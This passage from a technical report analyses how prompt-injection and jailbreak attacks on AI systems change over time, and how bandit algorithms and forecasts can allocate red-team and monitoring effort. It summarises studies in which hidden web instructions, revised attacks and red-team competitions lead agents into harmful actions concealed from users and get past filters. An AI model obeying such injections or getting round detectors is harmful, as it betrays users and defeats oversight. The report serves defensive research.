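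Nearly all the other jailbreaks come from forums and prompt-sharing sites, where the date shows when someone posted a prompt, not when anyone used it. Only 54 came from logs of real conversations with a chatbot. The study also assumes that attackers either don't know about the detector or don't try to get around it, which makes them close to the oblivious attacker of the theory. Its results therefore describe how jailbreaks spread and change when people aren't trying to evade this detector.

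### Instructions hidden in web pages

Hidden instructions are easier to study, because anybody can search public web pages for them. Khodayari, Acharya and Zhang (2026), in *Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild*, searched 1.2 billion web addresses from an October 2025 crawl for nearly 4,000 telltale phrases. After checking the matches and adding others from two search engines for internet-connected machines, they confirmed about 15,400 cases. They grouped similar wordings into 363 templates, 54 of which accounted for 95% of the cases. The most common template accounted for 23%, and 144 appeared only once.

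This is a great deal of repetition, but a search for known phrases is bound to find known attacks. It would have missed disguised instructions, most instructions in languages other than English, and anything really new. Many of the cases are also hardly attacks. Thousands come from site owners who want to stop AI systems from copying their pages or to expose bots that fill in forms, and only 13 were attempts to steal data.

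The hidden instructions also seem to last. Khodayari and colleagues looked up older copies of the affected pages in the Internet Archive. Where a copy existed, it already contained hidden instructions in 93% of cases three months earlier, 77% six months earlier and 66% a year earlier. These figures overstate persistence, because they start from instructions that survived until October 2025 and leave out any that somebody had already removed. Looking forward gives a different impression. When the researchers revisited pages in January 2026 to check instructions placed in the visible part of the page's code, about 34% of those instructions had gone. (The two groups of pages are not the same. The first includes instructions in the technical headers that a site sends with every page, which owners probably change less often.)

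Google ran similar searches on several versions of the same public archive and found 32% more malicious cases in February 2026 than in November 2025. If the rise was similar in every attack family, it doesn't affect the allocation. Google also found that most of the attempts were simple and that few used the advanced methods security researchers had published in 2025. A team that had used the research literature to forecast attacks on websites would have prepared for the wrong ones, at least until February 2026. Google expects the attacks to grow in scale and sophistication soon.

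The best record of how the mix of attacks changes comes from a browser agent, an AI system that reads web pages and acts on them for a user. In *BrowseSafe++*, Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026) collected hidden instructions that one such agent encountered between September 2025 and September 2026. They sorted 30,552 distinct texts by type of attack, position on the page and goal, and counted how often a combination of the three appeared for the first time.

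| Period | Distinct texts | New combinations | Texts per new combination |
|---|---|---|---|
| September 2025 | 1,573 | 202 | 8 |
| October–December 2025 | 13,500 | 279 | 48 |
| January–March 2026 | 4,281 | 42 | 102 |
| April–June 2026 | 7,437 | 72 | 103 |
| July–September 2026 | 3,761 | 19 | 198 |

The last column suggests that real novelty was becoming less common, at least at this level of detail. Chen and colleagues emphasise that new combinations kept appearing, but a running total of combinations can only go up. It would rise for a while even if attackers never changed, because rare combinations take time to appear.

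The shift in the mix of attack types is stronger evidence of change. Attacks that try to give the agent a new role rose from 21.4% of distinct texts in the last quarter of 2025 to 34.8% in the third quarter of 2026, while attacks that lead the agent through several steps fell from 27.7% to 24.2%. A team that had chosen in late 2025 to work only on the more common of these two types would have been working on the less common one by the third quarter of 2026.

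Even so, a stale forecast would have given a lower regret bound than plain Hedge. Suppose a team treats all distinct texts as equally harmful, scales each week's harm to 1, and uses the late-2025 mix as its forecast for a whole year. Suppose also that no type's share moves more than 13.4 percentage points from the forecast. With 24 types, the proportional rule and the best learning rate, the optimistic bound on regret over 52 weeks is 2.4 weeks' worth of harm, compared with 9.1 for plain Hedge. In both cases, the best fixed allocation would still miss well over half the harm.

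Quarterly figures may hide larger swings from week to week, and small teams would also see random variation in their samples. A team that sees 20 attacks a week would typically misjudge a 35% share by about 11 percentage points, which is nearly as much as the share of role attacks changed in nine months. Such a team would do better to base its forecast on an average of several weeks than on the last week alone.

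Like the web searches, the record can miss entire kinds of attack, because it includes only pages that the agent's own detector or one of 25 text patterns flagged. It also counts each distinct text once, however many pages carried it. It can't show whether attackers changed because of the agent's defences or copied one another.

### How new attacks arrive

Public competitions show more clearly when people discover an attack, because organisers log failed attempts as well as successes. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) describes a three-week competition in which 464 people tried to make 13 AI models carry out harmful actions and conceal them from the user. They made about 272,000 attempts, of which 8,648 succeeded. The success rate per attempt ranged from 0.5% for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro.

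For every model, the number of successes grew roughly in proportion to the number of attempts, so the first few thousand attempts would have allowed a fair guess at how many of the next thousand would succeed. Predicting which attacks would succeed was harder. Against several models, successes came faster for a while between 4,000 and 9,000 attempts, probably because somebody had found an effective method and reused it. One template, with only small changes, worked in 21 of the 41 scenarios and on nine models. Dziemian and colleagues identified five groups of such reusable attacks, and in four of them a single participant had contributed every attack.

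A change that depends on one person's idea is almost impossible to predict from past frequencies. Once the idea is public, attackers repeat it, and the following weeks become predictable again. A forecast that copies the last round then makes only one large error, as with the sudden switch discussed earlier.

The competition's results also suggest that teams protecting weaker models can use successful attacks on stronger ones as early warning. Attacks that had beaten Claude Opus 4.5, the most resistant model, worked on the other models 44% to 81% of the time, though only 44 of the retested attacks had originally beaten Opus 4.5, so the exact percentages are uncertain. Attacks that had beaten Qwen3 VL 235B, a much weaker model, never worked on Opus 4.5, so success against a weak model isn't a useful forecast for a strong one. Unlike many real attackers, the contestants could see the conversation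 and knew the exact action they had to trigger. The competition also lasted only three weeks, which is too short to show how attackers respond when a developer retrains a model.

The harm done by the first large error depends on how well existing defences handle unfamiliar attacks. In *AdaptiveGuard*, Yang, Fu and colleagues (2025) disguised each of 100 unsafe requests in three ways that were absent from the training of LlamaGuard, a widely used filter. LlamaGuard blocked 72% of the plain requests but only 50%, 20% and 12% of the disguised versions. The researchers' own filter, which detects unfamiliar prompts and trains on them, typically reached its best performance on a new attack after two updates. The researchers chose when each attack arrived in this laboratory test, so the results don't show how often unfamiliar attacks occur in practice.

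The mix of attacks also affects which defence works best. In *Prompt Injection Detection is Regime-Dependent*, Akinrele and Gowda (2026) compared several kinds of detector and found that none was best on every set of test prompts. Large neural networks did best overall, but a simple word-based method was competitive on one difficult set. A forecast could therefore help a team choose its detectors as well as assign its analysts.

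### Fixed attacks and attackers who revise them

The evidence so far mostly concerns attacks as they were first written. Chen and colleagues also measured what happens when the attacker keeps trying. They took 1,024 tasks from their collection and ran the original hidden instructions against seven AI agents. If an attack failed, a program revised it based on the agent's response and tried again, up to 64 attempts in all.

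| Agent | Original attack succeeds | Succeeds within 64 attempts |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 2.1% | 30.7% |
| GPT-5.5 | 0.5% | 65.2% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.6% | 78.8% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 2.9% | 92.9% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 4.0% | 93.6% |
| DeepSeek V3.1 | 2.9% | 95.0% |
| Kimi K2 | 0.6% | 95.4% |

Revising the attacks changed the agents' ranking as well as their level of vulnerability. Kimi K2 looked safer than Claude Sonnet 5 against the original attacks but was far more vulnerable to the revised ones. A red team that used the first column to forecast where to find weaknesses would have neglected Kimi K2, the agent that most needed its attention.

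Some of the increase may come from extra attempts rather than clever revision. If each repetition of an original attack had an independent 0.6% chance of succeeding against Kimi K2, at least one of 64 repetitions would succeed about 32% of the time, far below 95%. For Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite, the same calculation gives 93%, almost exactly the observed rate. Independence is an extreme assumption, because an agent that ignored a text once will usually ignore it again, but the experiment had no group that only repeated the original text. The adaptive test also left out the newest models in the study, such as GPT-6 Astra.

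A detector trained on past attacks slowed the attacker but didn't stop it. Chen and colleagues put one in front of Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite, and it blocked 94.5% of the pages containing the original attacks. But the attacker still succeeded on 60% of tasks within eight attempts, compared with 79% without the detector, and on 84% within 64 attempts, compared with 94%. A monitoring team that tested the detector only on past attacks would greatly overestimate how well it stops an attacker who can keep trying.

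Earlier work supports the same conclusion. *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (2025), on another public competition, reports attack success rates near 100% across a range of models and scenarios. Gavish (2026), writing from the developer's side in *Google Workspace’s continuous approach to mitigating indirect prompt injections*, says that indirect prompt injection is "not the kind of technical problem you 'solve' and move on".

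The loss a forecast has to predict depends on who is attacking as well as on which attack family they use. A family that is nearly harmless when people copy old texts can be very harmful when one person spends an afternoon improving them.

### Software patching and ranger patrols

Older fields have used forecasts for years to decide where to focus their defences, and some have checked the results. Organisations can't fix every known software flaw at once, for example, so they need to guess which ones attackers will use. FIRST, an international association of incident-response teams, runs the Exploit Prediction Scoring System, which estimates the probability that attackers will exploit each published flaw in the next 30 days.

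FIRST's figures for October 2023 compare two ways of choosing which flaws to fix. Of about 139,000 published flaws, its data showed attackers exploiting about 3,900 within 30 days. Fixing every flaw with a severity rating of at least 7 out of 10 would have covered 82% of the exploited flaws but required fixing 57% of the whole list. Fixing only those with a forecast probability of at least 10% would have covered 63% of the exploited flaws and required fixing 2.7% of the list. At these cut-offs, the forecast rule covered about three quarters as many exploited flaws as the severity rule, with about a twentieth as many fixes. A team with more time could lower the 10% cut-off to cover more exploited flaws.

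This success probably depends on attackers reusing the same attack on many targets. An attack on a widespread flaw works on thousands of machines, so attackers have a reason to keep using it even when everybody knows about it. The figures show that the forecasts identified the flaws that attackers used, but not how many break-ins the forecasts prevented, or whether attackers would move to lower-scoring flaws if every organisation patched by the score.

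Wildlife protection researchers have gone further and tested forecasts in the field. In 2017, Gholami, Ford and colleagues reported a five-month controlled test in and around Uganda's Queen Elizabeth National Park. Rangers patrolled more than 450 square kilometres, including areas where a model predicted a lot of snaring and areas where it predicted little. They found more snares and snared animals where the model had predicted more snaring.

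Finding more snares is an immediate benefit, but it doesn't show whether the forecast would stay accurate if rangers followed it for years. The studies mentioned earlier found that patrols deter some poaching and move some of it elsewhere, so a forecast trained on old patrols could send rangers to places that poachers have left. Someone attacking a chatbot can change methods more easily than poachers can change locations, because poachers need animals and paths.

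### Three streams of attack

Attacks on AI systems can be sorted into three streams that differ in what stays the same from week to week.

| Stream | What stays the same | Suitable forecast | What makes it fail |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mass reuse of known attacks | Most of the text | Last week's losses or a running average | Attackers abandon a text once it stops working |
| Slow drift | Most of the mix | An average of recent weeks | A new family arrives suddenly |
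| Targeted probing | The target and the attacker's goal | The likely response to each possible allocation | The attacker knows or wants something unexpected |

*Mass reuse* is highly predictable. People copy jailbreaks from websites, site owners put the same instructions on hundreds of pages, and contestants reuse templates that have worked before. These attackers behave almost as if they were oblivious. But predicting them well may not help much, because a filter that already recognises a text can stop it without an analyst. In the browser study, the original texts succeeded on at most 4% of tasks even without the added detector.

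*Slow drift* is fairly predictable over weeks and less so over months. In both the jailbreak data and the browser data, one month's attacks were a good predictor of the next month's, but a detector or allocation left unchanged for most of a year became noticeably worse. An optimistic algorithm has an advantage over a fixed plan here, though regular retraining and a simple average may provide most of it. Outside intelligence becomes valuable when a new family of attacks is about to appear, provided it describes what attackers are actually starting to use. Google's finding about unused research methods suggests that knowing an attack is possible does little to help predict when it will become common.

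*Targeted probing* is only partly predictable. A defender can reasonably expect a persistent attacker to find something that works, and can sometimes tell which goals are harder to achieve. In the browser study, attacks that had to change files or settings succeeded less often than attacks that only had to change the agent's answer. But the attacker's next method depends on what the defence has just stopped, so past frequencies are a poor guide to it. If the defender reallocates red-teaming or monitoring because of a forecast, the attacker may respond by switching methods, which would make the forecast wrong.

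Counting attacks understates the importance of attackers who revise their attempts. Suppose 95 of every 100 attackers paste in a known text that works 1% of the time, and the other five keep revising until they succeed 80% of the time. The first group causes about one successful attack and the second causes four. A forecast could predict the first group perfectly and still provide no information about the second, which causes four-fifths of the successful attacks. These proportions are invented, though the success rates are within the range that Chen and colleagues observed. Nobody knows the true proportions, and they surely differ between a free chatbot and a system that can move money.

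A monitoring team could therefore have a very accurate forecast that it hardly needs. If probing causes most of the harm, the team should judge a forecast by how well it predicts the harm in each family, not the number of attacks. It should also be slow to take effort away from families with few attacks, since there may be few only because nobody has seriously tried them.

### What nobody has measured

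There seems to be no public record of the harm done by attacks that got through, by attack family and round, which is the quantity the theory uses. The browser data come closest, but they are quarterly counts of attacks that a detector or text pattern recognised, and they do not include the harm those attacks caused. Without weekly losses, we cannot calculate the forecast error D_T for a real system or tell whether a sophisticated forecast would have beaten an average of the last few weeks.

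The attacks that matter most may be the least likely to appear in any dataset. *Prompt Injection Attacks on Agentic Coding Assistants* (2026), a review of the field, warns that published attacks may be a biased sample because skilled attackers may never disclose their successes. Company logs would help, but they leave out whatever the company failed to notice. The large web searches miss most social media, anything behind a login, and all private email.

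The largest gap in the public data is how attackers react to changes in defence. Poaching researchers have years of records linking patrol effort to what poachers did next, but nothing comparable seems to be public for AI systems. Nobody outside the companies can therefore say what fraction of attackers change their methods when a defender moves its effort, or how long they take. In the earlier example with two targets, that fraction determined whether the defender should follow the forecast. The policy regret guarantees depend on how long attackers remember past defences, which is also unknown.

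Some kinds of attack have hardly any dated records. Piet and colleagues left out multi-turn jailbreaks and jailbreaks written for a single harmful purpose, and they note that these could drift differently. Both take more work than pasting in a popular prompt, so they may well be more common among attackers who choose their targets.

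## What happens when a learning algorithm allocates red-team effort?

A red team can collect the records that monitoring teams lack, because it launches the attacks itself and sees how each one ends. Several research groups have let a bandit algorithm choose which attack to launch next. Their algorithms maximise a reward, usually 1 if the attack gets a harmful answer and 0 if it doesn't, so the loss is one minus the reward. In almost all of these experiments, the tested system stays the same throughout.

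### Learning which attacks succeed

The *RedTWIZ* team had seven families of attack on AI coding assistants and compared four ways of choosing among them:

- *Round robin* takes the families in turn.
- *Epsilon-greedy* picks the family with the highest success rate so far, except that a fixed fraction of the time (here 30%) it picks one at random.
- *UCB*, short for upper confidence bound, adds a bonus to each family's success rate, larger for families with fewer tests, and picks the highest total.
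- *Thompson sampling* keeps a probability distribution over each family's true success rate, draws a value from each, and picks the family with the highest draw.

Each run began with 200 round-robin conversations, and then the method chose the family for 200 more. The target models did not change. The table gives the success rates in the second 200.

| Target model | Round robin | Epsilon-greedy | UCB | Thompson sampling |
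|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet v2 | 29.0% | 57.0% | 65.5% | 70.5% |
| Amazon Nova Pro | 80.0% | 85.0% | 87.5% | 87.0% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 78.0% | 85.0% | 84.0% | 84.0% |

Learning roughly doubled the success rate against Claude, but it may have added almost nothing against Llama. The 78% success rate given for round-robin on Llama seems to be a mistake, since the successes listed for the seven families add up to 164 out of 200, or 82%. Learning beats 82% by only two or three points, a difference that chance could easily produce.

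The three learning methods did equally well on Llama, though they allocated their conversations very differently. Epsilon-greedy used 147 of its 200 conversations on one family. Thompson sampling used 121 on the same family and never tried two of the others. UCB used no more than 57 on any family, which is why the team chose it. When UCB also had to choose among ten kinds of malicious code, it spread its requests almost evenly, probably because it had too few results on any one kind to stop exploring.

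The team then entered an Amazon competition whose targets did change, because rival teams strengthened their models between tournaments. It scored 27.83% in the first tournament with four families and no planner, and 34.93% in the second with seven families and UCB as the planner. In the third, against stronger models, it scored 12.29%. The team added the extra families and the planner at the same time, so we can't tell how much the planner contributed, and nobody compared the four methods against the changing models.

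The planner also made some odd allocations. Against one model in the second tournament, it gave 111 conversations to a family that succeeded 25% of the time and only 69 to one that succeeded 43.5% of the time. This may be because it learned from the team's own automatic judges, while the organisers scored the results by their own guidelines. The team's judge of malicious code was right 79% of the time on test data.

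In *Red-Bandit*, Ziakas, Loo and colleagues (2025) trained ten attack-writing models, each in a single style such as slang or historical scenarios, and used a bandit algorithm to choose the style. The targets were again fixed. With one attempt at each harmful request against GPT-4o, epsilon-greedy succeeded on 36.6% of requests and UCB, which explores more, on 29.8%. UCB's extra exploration helped only when it had ten attempts, where it succeeded on 93.3% of requests compared with 85.6% for epsilon-greedy.

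It is less clear how much of this success comes from the bandit algorithm. In a test on Llama 3.1 8B with one attempt per request, choosing styles at random succeeded 55.8% of the time and the bandit algorithm 58.7%, a difference of three requests out of 104. The algorithm helped more when the attack-writing models had no special training, raising success from 38.5% to 50.9%. Learning where to attack probably helps less when every family is already strong.

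Ziakas and colleagues' two algorithms favoured the same style for only one of four models. On GPT-3.5 Turbo, epsilon-greedy put 71.3% of its attempts into uncommon dialects and 5.7% into historical scenarios, while UCB put 10.3% into uncommon dialects and 34.7% into historical scenarios. Ziakas and colleagues suggest that the favoured styles reveal a model's particular weaknesses, but an algorithm can also settle on a style because of a few early successes, so a team should be wary of using these shares as a forecast.

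The figures for GPT-4o and for the random-choice test count an answer as harmful if it contains no phrase from a list of refusals. That measure can be badly wrong. *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks* (Nguyen, Menon and colleagues, 2026) found that one kind of attack succeeded 96.0% of the time by keyword matching but 2.7% according to a stricter judge. On a second benchmark, where a trained classifier judged the answers, UCB in Red-Bandit still succeeded on 70.5% to 95.0% of requests within 20 attempts, depending on the model.

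In *Jailbreaking for the Average Jane*, Shukla, Ritik and colleagues (2026) directly measured the regret of several bandit algorithms choosing among 70 attacks. They note that when the model is fixed, the whole sequence of rewards is fixed in advance, which makes the target oblivious in the sense used earlier. These experiments show that a bandit algorithm can learn a fixed system's weaknesses within a few hundred attempts, at least when some families of attacks work much better than others. They don't show how well it would adapt to a system that changes.

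### More successes, fewer discoveries

A developer learns little from repeated successes with the same trick. In *Adaptive Instruction Composition for Automated LLM Red-Teaming*, Zymet, Luo and colleagues (2026) tried to maximise variety as well as success. For each attempt, their system draws 500 random pairs, each combining one of 50,500 harmful requests with one of 13,311 tactics. A small neural network that learns from earlier results picks one pair using a form of Thompson sampling, and a language model writes an attack from it. The system may not reuse a pair that has succeeded.

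Each run made 10,000 attempts against a fixed model. One setting, called subtle, explored widely, and another, called aggressive, concentrated on what had worked. The table shows the results for Llama 3 70B.

| | Random pairs | Subtle | Aggressive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Successful attacks | 876 | 1,552 | 4,500 |
| Different requests among them | 864 | 1,321 | 1,052 |
| Different tactics among them | 876 | 1,414 | 2,933 |

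The aggressive setting had nearly three times as many successes as the subtle one but covered 20% fewer harmful requests. The ban on reusing successful pairs of requests and tactics did little to prevent the lower coverage, because there are about 672 million pairs and the system could combine the same request with another tactic. But the aggressive setting found twice as many tactics that worked. Which setting is better therefore depends on whether the developer wants to know which harmful requests succeed or which tactics work.

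An algorithm can also aim directly for new discoveries. *Optimal discovery with probabilistic expert advice* (2012) proposes one called Good-UCB, which estimates the chance that the next test of each family will reveal something new. It uses the Good-Turing estimator, which in its basic form divides the number of items seen exactly once by the number of tests. Suppose 100 tests of hidden instructions succeed 50 times but expose only five weaknesses, ten times each, while 100 tests of ciphers succeed six times and expose six different weaknesses. The estimates are 0% for hidden instructions and 6% for ciphers. Good-UCB adds a bonus for uncertainty, as UCB does, and would test ciphers next, even though they succeed about an eighth as often.

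To use this method, the team has to decide when two successful attacks expose the same weakness. If it counts every new wording as a discovery, it will see almost every discovery only once, and the estimate will revert to the success rate.

### A rare and severe family

Success rates also don't measure how much harm each success would do. Suppose attacks in one family succeed 40% of the time and do 1 unit of harm each, while those in another succeed 2% of the time and do 100 units each. A test of the second family exposes 2 units of harm on average, five times as much as a test of the first.

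The team tests each family 100 times and then uses UCB, with the same bonus as in RedTWIZ, to choose the next 200 tests. If the first results are close to the true rates, UCB assigns all 200 to the first family. Those tests find about 80 more successes, totaling 80 units of harm. Testing the second family 200 times instead would find about four more successes, totaling 400 units.

Rewarding the algorithm for harm instead of success solves only part of this problem. The first 100 tests of the second family have a 13% chance of all failing, which would leave the algorithm with no sign that the family is dangerous. Reserving 5% of later tests for each family gives little protection, since ten tests have only an 18% chance of producing a success, and the team needs about 150 for a 95% chance. The team should therefore decide the lowest success rate at which a severe attack would still matter,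 and use it to set a minimum number of tests, whatever the algorithm has learned.

*Learning-Based Automated Adversarial Red-Teaming for Robustness Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2025) measures attack success, unique findings per unit of time, how many of six threat categories the findings cover, and how severe and novel they are. An allocation algorithm could use any of these measures as its reward, but the algorithms discussed above mostly use success.

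### Rewards that fall because of the team's own choices

Developers fix what a red team finds, so the team's tests lower its later rewards. *Rotting Bandits* (2017) studies a simple version of this problem, in which an option's average reward depends only on how many times the learner has chosen it and never rises.

Regret against the best single family makes little sense here. Suppose the first test of any family exposes 1 unit of harm, the second half a unit, the third a quarter, and so on. Eight tests of one family expose about 2 units in total, while two tests of each of four families expose 6. A team could therefore do badly even with very low regret against the best single family. *Rotting bandits are not harder than stochastic ones* (2018) uses a stricter standard by measuring regret against the best possible division of the tests among the options.

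Rewards may also fall for reasons unrelated to the team's tests, such as a general safety update. *A single algorithm for both restless and rested rotting bandits* (Seznec, Menard and colleagues, 2020) gives an algorithm that handles either cause without requiring the team to identify it. For each option, the algorithm averages the rewards from the latest test, the latest two, the latest three and so on. It adds a margin for chance to each average, which is smaller the more tests the average includes. The lowest total is the option's score, and the algorithm chooses the option with the highest score.

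Suppose a family succeeded in 80% of its first 200 tests, and then a patch made the next 100 fail. At round 1,000, with the constants used in the proof, the average of all 300 tests plus its margin is 0.75. The average of the last 100 plus its margin is 0.37, so the score falls to 0.37. The algorithm therefore discounts the old successes without being notified of the patch, though it needs many failed tests to do so.

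However, Seznec and colleagues prove that no algorithm can avoid regret proportional to the number of rounds when rewards fall both with repeated testing and with time. For example, a team might have 1,000 tests to make. Each test of hidden instructions exposes 1 unit of harm, but these tests may expose nothing more after the first 500. Each test of ciphers exposes half a unit until a new release, halfway through, permanently blocks cipher attacks.

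If hidden instructions will run out of weaknesses to find, the team should test ciphers first and save hidden instructions for after the release. If they won't, it should skip ciphers. The team can't find out which is true until it has tested hidden instructions 500 times, and by then it is too late to test ciphers. Its best option is to split the first half equally between the two, which leaves it 125 units short of the best plan in either case. A forecast of how many weaknesses remain in hidden instructions would let the team choose the right plan, but a forecast of next week's rewards would not.

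Red teams usually face both kinds of decline, but rewards sometimes rise too, because a new release can reopen an old weakness. The algorithm of Seznec and colleagues relies on rewards never rising. If they can rise, a learner has to keep retesting families with poor records to detect the change.

OpenAI has run the most direct experiment with a changing target. In *GPT-Red*, Wallace, Choquette-Choo and colleagues (2026) trained an attacking model and several defending models at the same time. The attacker's success rate against a defender fell whenever that defender learned to resist a strategy, and rose again when the attacker found another. In early runs with only one defender, the attacker often settled on a narrow class of attacks, but training against many defenders encouraged it to look for weaknesses specific to each. The experiment shows that a red team's own work can make its early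 measurements of success rates out of date. It can't show which allocation algorithm is best, because the attacker invents its own strategies instead of dividing a budget among fixed families.

### Past results as a forecast

No published red-teaming experiment seems to use an optimistic algorithm. *Budgeted Attack Scheduling for LLM Red-Teaming* comes closest. In it, a red team starts with the success rates of 30 attacks on 50 earlier harmful requests, and can try up to five attacks on each new request. The table gives the share of requests on which at least one attack succeeded against GPT-5.2.

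| How the team ordered the attacks | No added defence | With a LlamaGuard filter |
|---|---|---|
| At random | 19.0% | not tested |
| Thompson sampling, no past rates | 64.0% | not tested |
| Past rates, fixed order | 77.0% | 19.0% |
| Thompson sampling, starting from past rates | 77.6% | 25.4% |
| Past rates and a language model's advice | 79.0% | 28.0% |
| Past rates, advice and results so far | 79.8% | 34.6% |

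Past rates were very valuable to a team that couldn't learn during testing, but much less valuable to one that could, since Thompson sampling reached 64% without them. The filter then changed which attacks worked. The attack with the best past record fell out of the top ten, and the one that had ranked seventh became the best. Using results from earlier requests helped the team adjust, though even the best method succeeded less than half as often as before. The defence stayed the same throughout each run, so the experiment covers only a single change made just before testing starts.

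Thompson sampling here counts each attack's past success rate as five imaginary tests. An attack that used to work 80% of the time starts with four extra successes and one extra failure, which stay in its record permanently. An optimistic algorithm would instead replace its forecast every round, which would suit a red team whose information changes during testing, for instance when the developer announces a patch.

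When a new version of a model comes out, the obvious forecast is the previous version's results. *REPRO* (2026) reports that attacks on an earlier version often work on later ones with little change, but it does not measure how often. *JailMeter* (2026) tested 11 attack methods on 12 models and found that attacks generally succeed less on newer versions in the same model family. If success fell equally in every attack family, the allocation would not change.

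Attack success does not always fall by the same amount, and sometimes it rises. Franco (2026), in *Measuring the Residual Jailbreak Surface of Frontier Large Language Models*, ran the same two attack families against three Anthropic models, using 7,826 harmful requests each time. In tree search, an attacking model tries many versions of a prompt and develops the promising ones. In persuasion, it rewrites the request once and gets no feedback. An attack counted as a success only if at least four of five judging models agreed.

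| Model | Tree search | Persuasion | Gap in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.8 | 8.52% | 3.00% | 5.52 |
| Fable 5 | 5.02% | 0.42% | 4.60 |
| Fable 5.1 | 8.75% | 7.63% | 1.12 |

The gap between the two families on Opus 4.8 predicted the gap on Fable 5 to within a point. But the gap on Fable 5 predicted the gap on Fable 5.1 poorly, and a team that had assumed no gap would have had about a third of the error. A team that had dropped persuasion after testing Fable 5 would have missed most of what changed. Franco used a different attacking model for Fable 5.1, which may explain part of the rise.

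Forecasts about families of attacks seem to transfer between models better than forecasts about individual prompts. In *TreeTeaming* (2026), which tested models that read images and text, prompts that had worked on one model succeeded 18.8% of the time on a more robust one, while new prompts based on the same strategies succeeded 81.6% of the time. Zymet and colleagues found that a selection policy learned on one model also helps on another. After training on Mistral 7B, their aggressive setting succeeded in 25.4% of attempts on Llama 3 70B without further learning, compared with 8.8% for random pairs and 45.0% when it learned on Llama itself.

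Past results are most likely to be misleading when the developer has trained a new release on the red team's own findings, because the attack families that succeeded most often before are probably the ones whose success rates have changed most. OpenAI trained GPT-5.6 on attacks from GPT-Red, and in a later exercise GPT-Red's success rate against it was below 4%. A red team in this position could use the old success rates as its forecast for families the developer did not address, and lower the rates for the other families by the average drop after earlier fixes.

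## How can a team find out whether its forecast is worth using?

A team can judge its forecast from about a year of records, if it starts keeping them before it relies on the forecast. The log below is an invented example that covers 52 weeks and the same four attack families as before. Each week's attacks would do 100 units of harm if nobody stopped them. Cipher attacks surge in week 27. Each half of the year has two kinds of week, in irregular order.

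| Weeks | Hidden instructions | Fiction | Ciphers | Long conversations | Number of such weeks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1–26 | 50 | 20 | 20 | 10 | 13 |
| 1–26 | 30 | 40 | 20 | 10 | 13 |
| 27–52 | 30 | 10 | 50 | 10 | 13 |
| 27–52 | 10 | 10 | 70 | 10 | 13 |

Week 1 is of the first kind, week 26 of the second and week 27 of the fourth. Apart from the surge, the kind of week changes 24 times. The team's analysts learned of the surge one week late, so they forecast 40, 30, 20 and 10 units for every week through week 27, and 20, 10, 60 and 10 for every week after that.

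### Scoring the forecast against simple rivals

The analysts should file each forecast before the week begins, with a number for every family, because people who already know the result tend to remember their guesses as better than they were. The team should also choose in advance the measure of error and the other forecasts to compare against. Three are easy to produce: zero for every family, last week's results, and the running average of all past weeks.

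An error common to all four families doesn't affect the allocation, so the team should leave it out by scoring each week's forecast as half the distance between its highest and lowest errors. In a week of the first kind, the analysts are 10 units too low on hidden instructions and 10 too high on fiction, so their forecast scores 10 units, or 0.1 on the usual scale. The zero forecast scores 0.2 that week, because the harms range from 10 to 50. Any other forecast that gives every family the same number also scores 0.2, and all such forecasts turn optimistic Hedge into plain Hedge. D_T is the sum of the squared scores, and the regret bound is √(2 D_T ln 4), as before.

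| Forecast | D_T | Bound on the year's regret, in units of harm |
|---|---|---|
| Analysts | 0.67 | 136 |
| Last week | 1.16 | 179 |
| Running average | about 2.0 | about 234 |
| Zero for every family | 2.50 | 263 |

The analysts' forecast lowers the bound by 127 units compared with no forecast, but by only 43 compared with copying last week. If the analysts take up much of the team's time, a reduction of 43 units out of 5,200 may not justify using them. These bounds also assume the ideal learning rate for each forecast, which the team can calculate only after the year ends.

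A bound limits regret in the worst case and doesn't predict how much harm the team will miss. If the team had put everybody on the family the analysts thought most harmful, it would have missed 2,660 units of harm. If it had followed the running average in the same way, it would have missed about 3,150, because that forecast takes some 13 weeks to rank ciphers above hidden instructions after ciphers have overtaken them. The difference is nearly 500 units, though the two bounds differ by only about 100. A team should therefore also calculate the harm that each forecast would have led it to miss, assuming the attacks would have been the same.

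With few rounds, a difference in D_T may be luck. In 25 weeks the analysts had a smaller error than the forecast that copied the previous week, in 26 they had a larger one, and in week 27 the errors were equal. The analysts' D_T is smaller because their errors in ordinary weeks were never more than 0.1, while the copied forecast was exactly right in half the weeks and off by 0.2 in nearly all the others. Over the year, their advantage in D_T is 3.4 times its standard error, if the weekly differences are independent. After 12 weeks with the same pattern, it would be about 1.6 times, which is too little to rely on.

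### Auditing at random

So far we have assumed that the team knows the harm in every family, but a real team knows mainly about the families it inspected. Suppose all four families do equal harm, and a forecast leads the team to spend 70% of its inspections on hidden instructions and 10% on each of the others. About 70% of what it finds will be hidden instructions. The forecast will look right, and the team will base next year's forecast on those findings.

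*Runaway Feedback Loops in Predictive Policing* (Ensign, Friedler and colleagues, 2017) models a police officer who visits one of two districts each day, with probabilities based on the crimes officers have previously found in each. The paper proves that if a visit finds a crime 10% of the time in one district and 11% in the other, the officer eventually goes only to the second. If the rates are equal, the long-run split of visits is random and depends on the starting counts.

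Including crimes that residents report reduces the bias, because those reports don't depend on where the officers went, but it doesn't remove the bias entirely. Based on estimated drug use in two areas of Oakland, the first area should get 56.7% of the visits. The model sends all the visits there when it uses only crimes that officers discover themselves. When it gives reported and discovered crimes equal weight, its equations give about 60%. A monitoring team could similarly use complaints from users or warnings from other companies.

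The importance weighting described earlier corrects this. In the example with 70% and 10%, each hidden-instruction attack the team finds counts for a seventh as much as an attack found in another family, so the four families have equal weighted counts. This works only if every family has some chance of inspection and the team records that chance, so the team has to spend part of its effort on requests it picks at random.

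Tax authorities have long faced this problem. The US Internal Revenue Service audits suspicious returns to recover money. It also audits about 15,000 random returns a year to estimate how much tax goes unpaid. *Integrating Reward Maximization and Population Estimation* (Henderson, Chugg and colleagues, 2022) used the random audits from 2006 to 2014 to simulate whether one system could do both jobs. Each method tested chose 600 returns a year.

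| Method | Unpaid tax found | Bias in estimated average | Standard deviation of the estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| All at random | $12.7 million | 1.5% | 14.7% |
| Highest predicted amounts | $43.6 million | 16.4% | 8.8% |
| Mostly highest, a tenth at random | $41.3 million | 6.1% | 7.5% |
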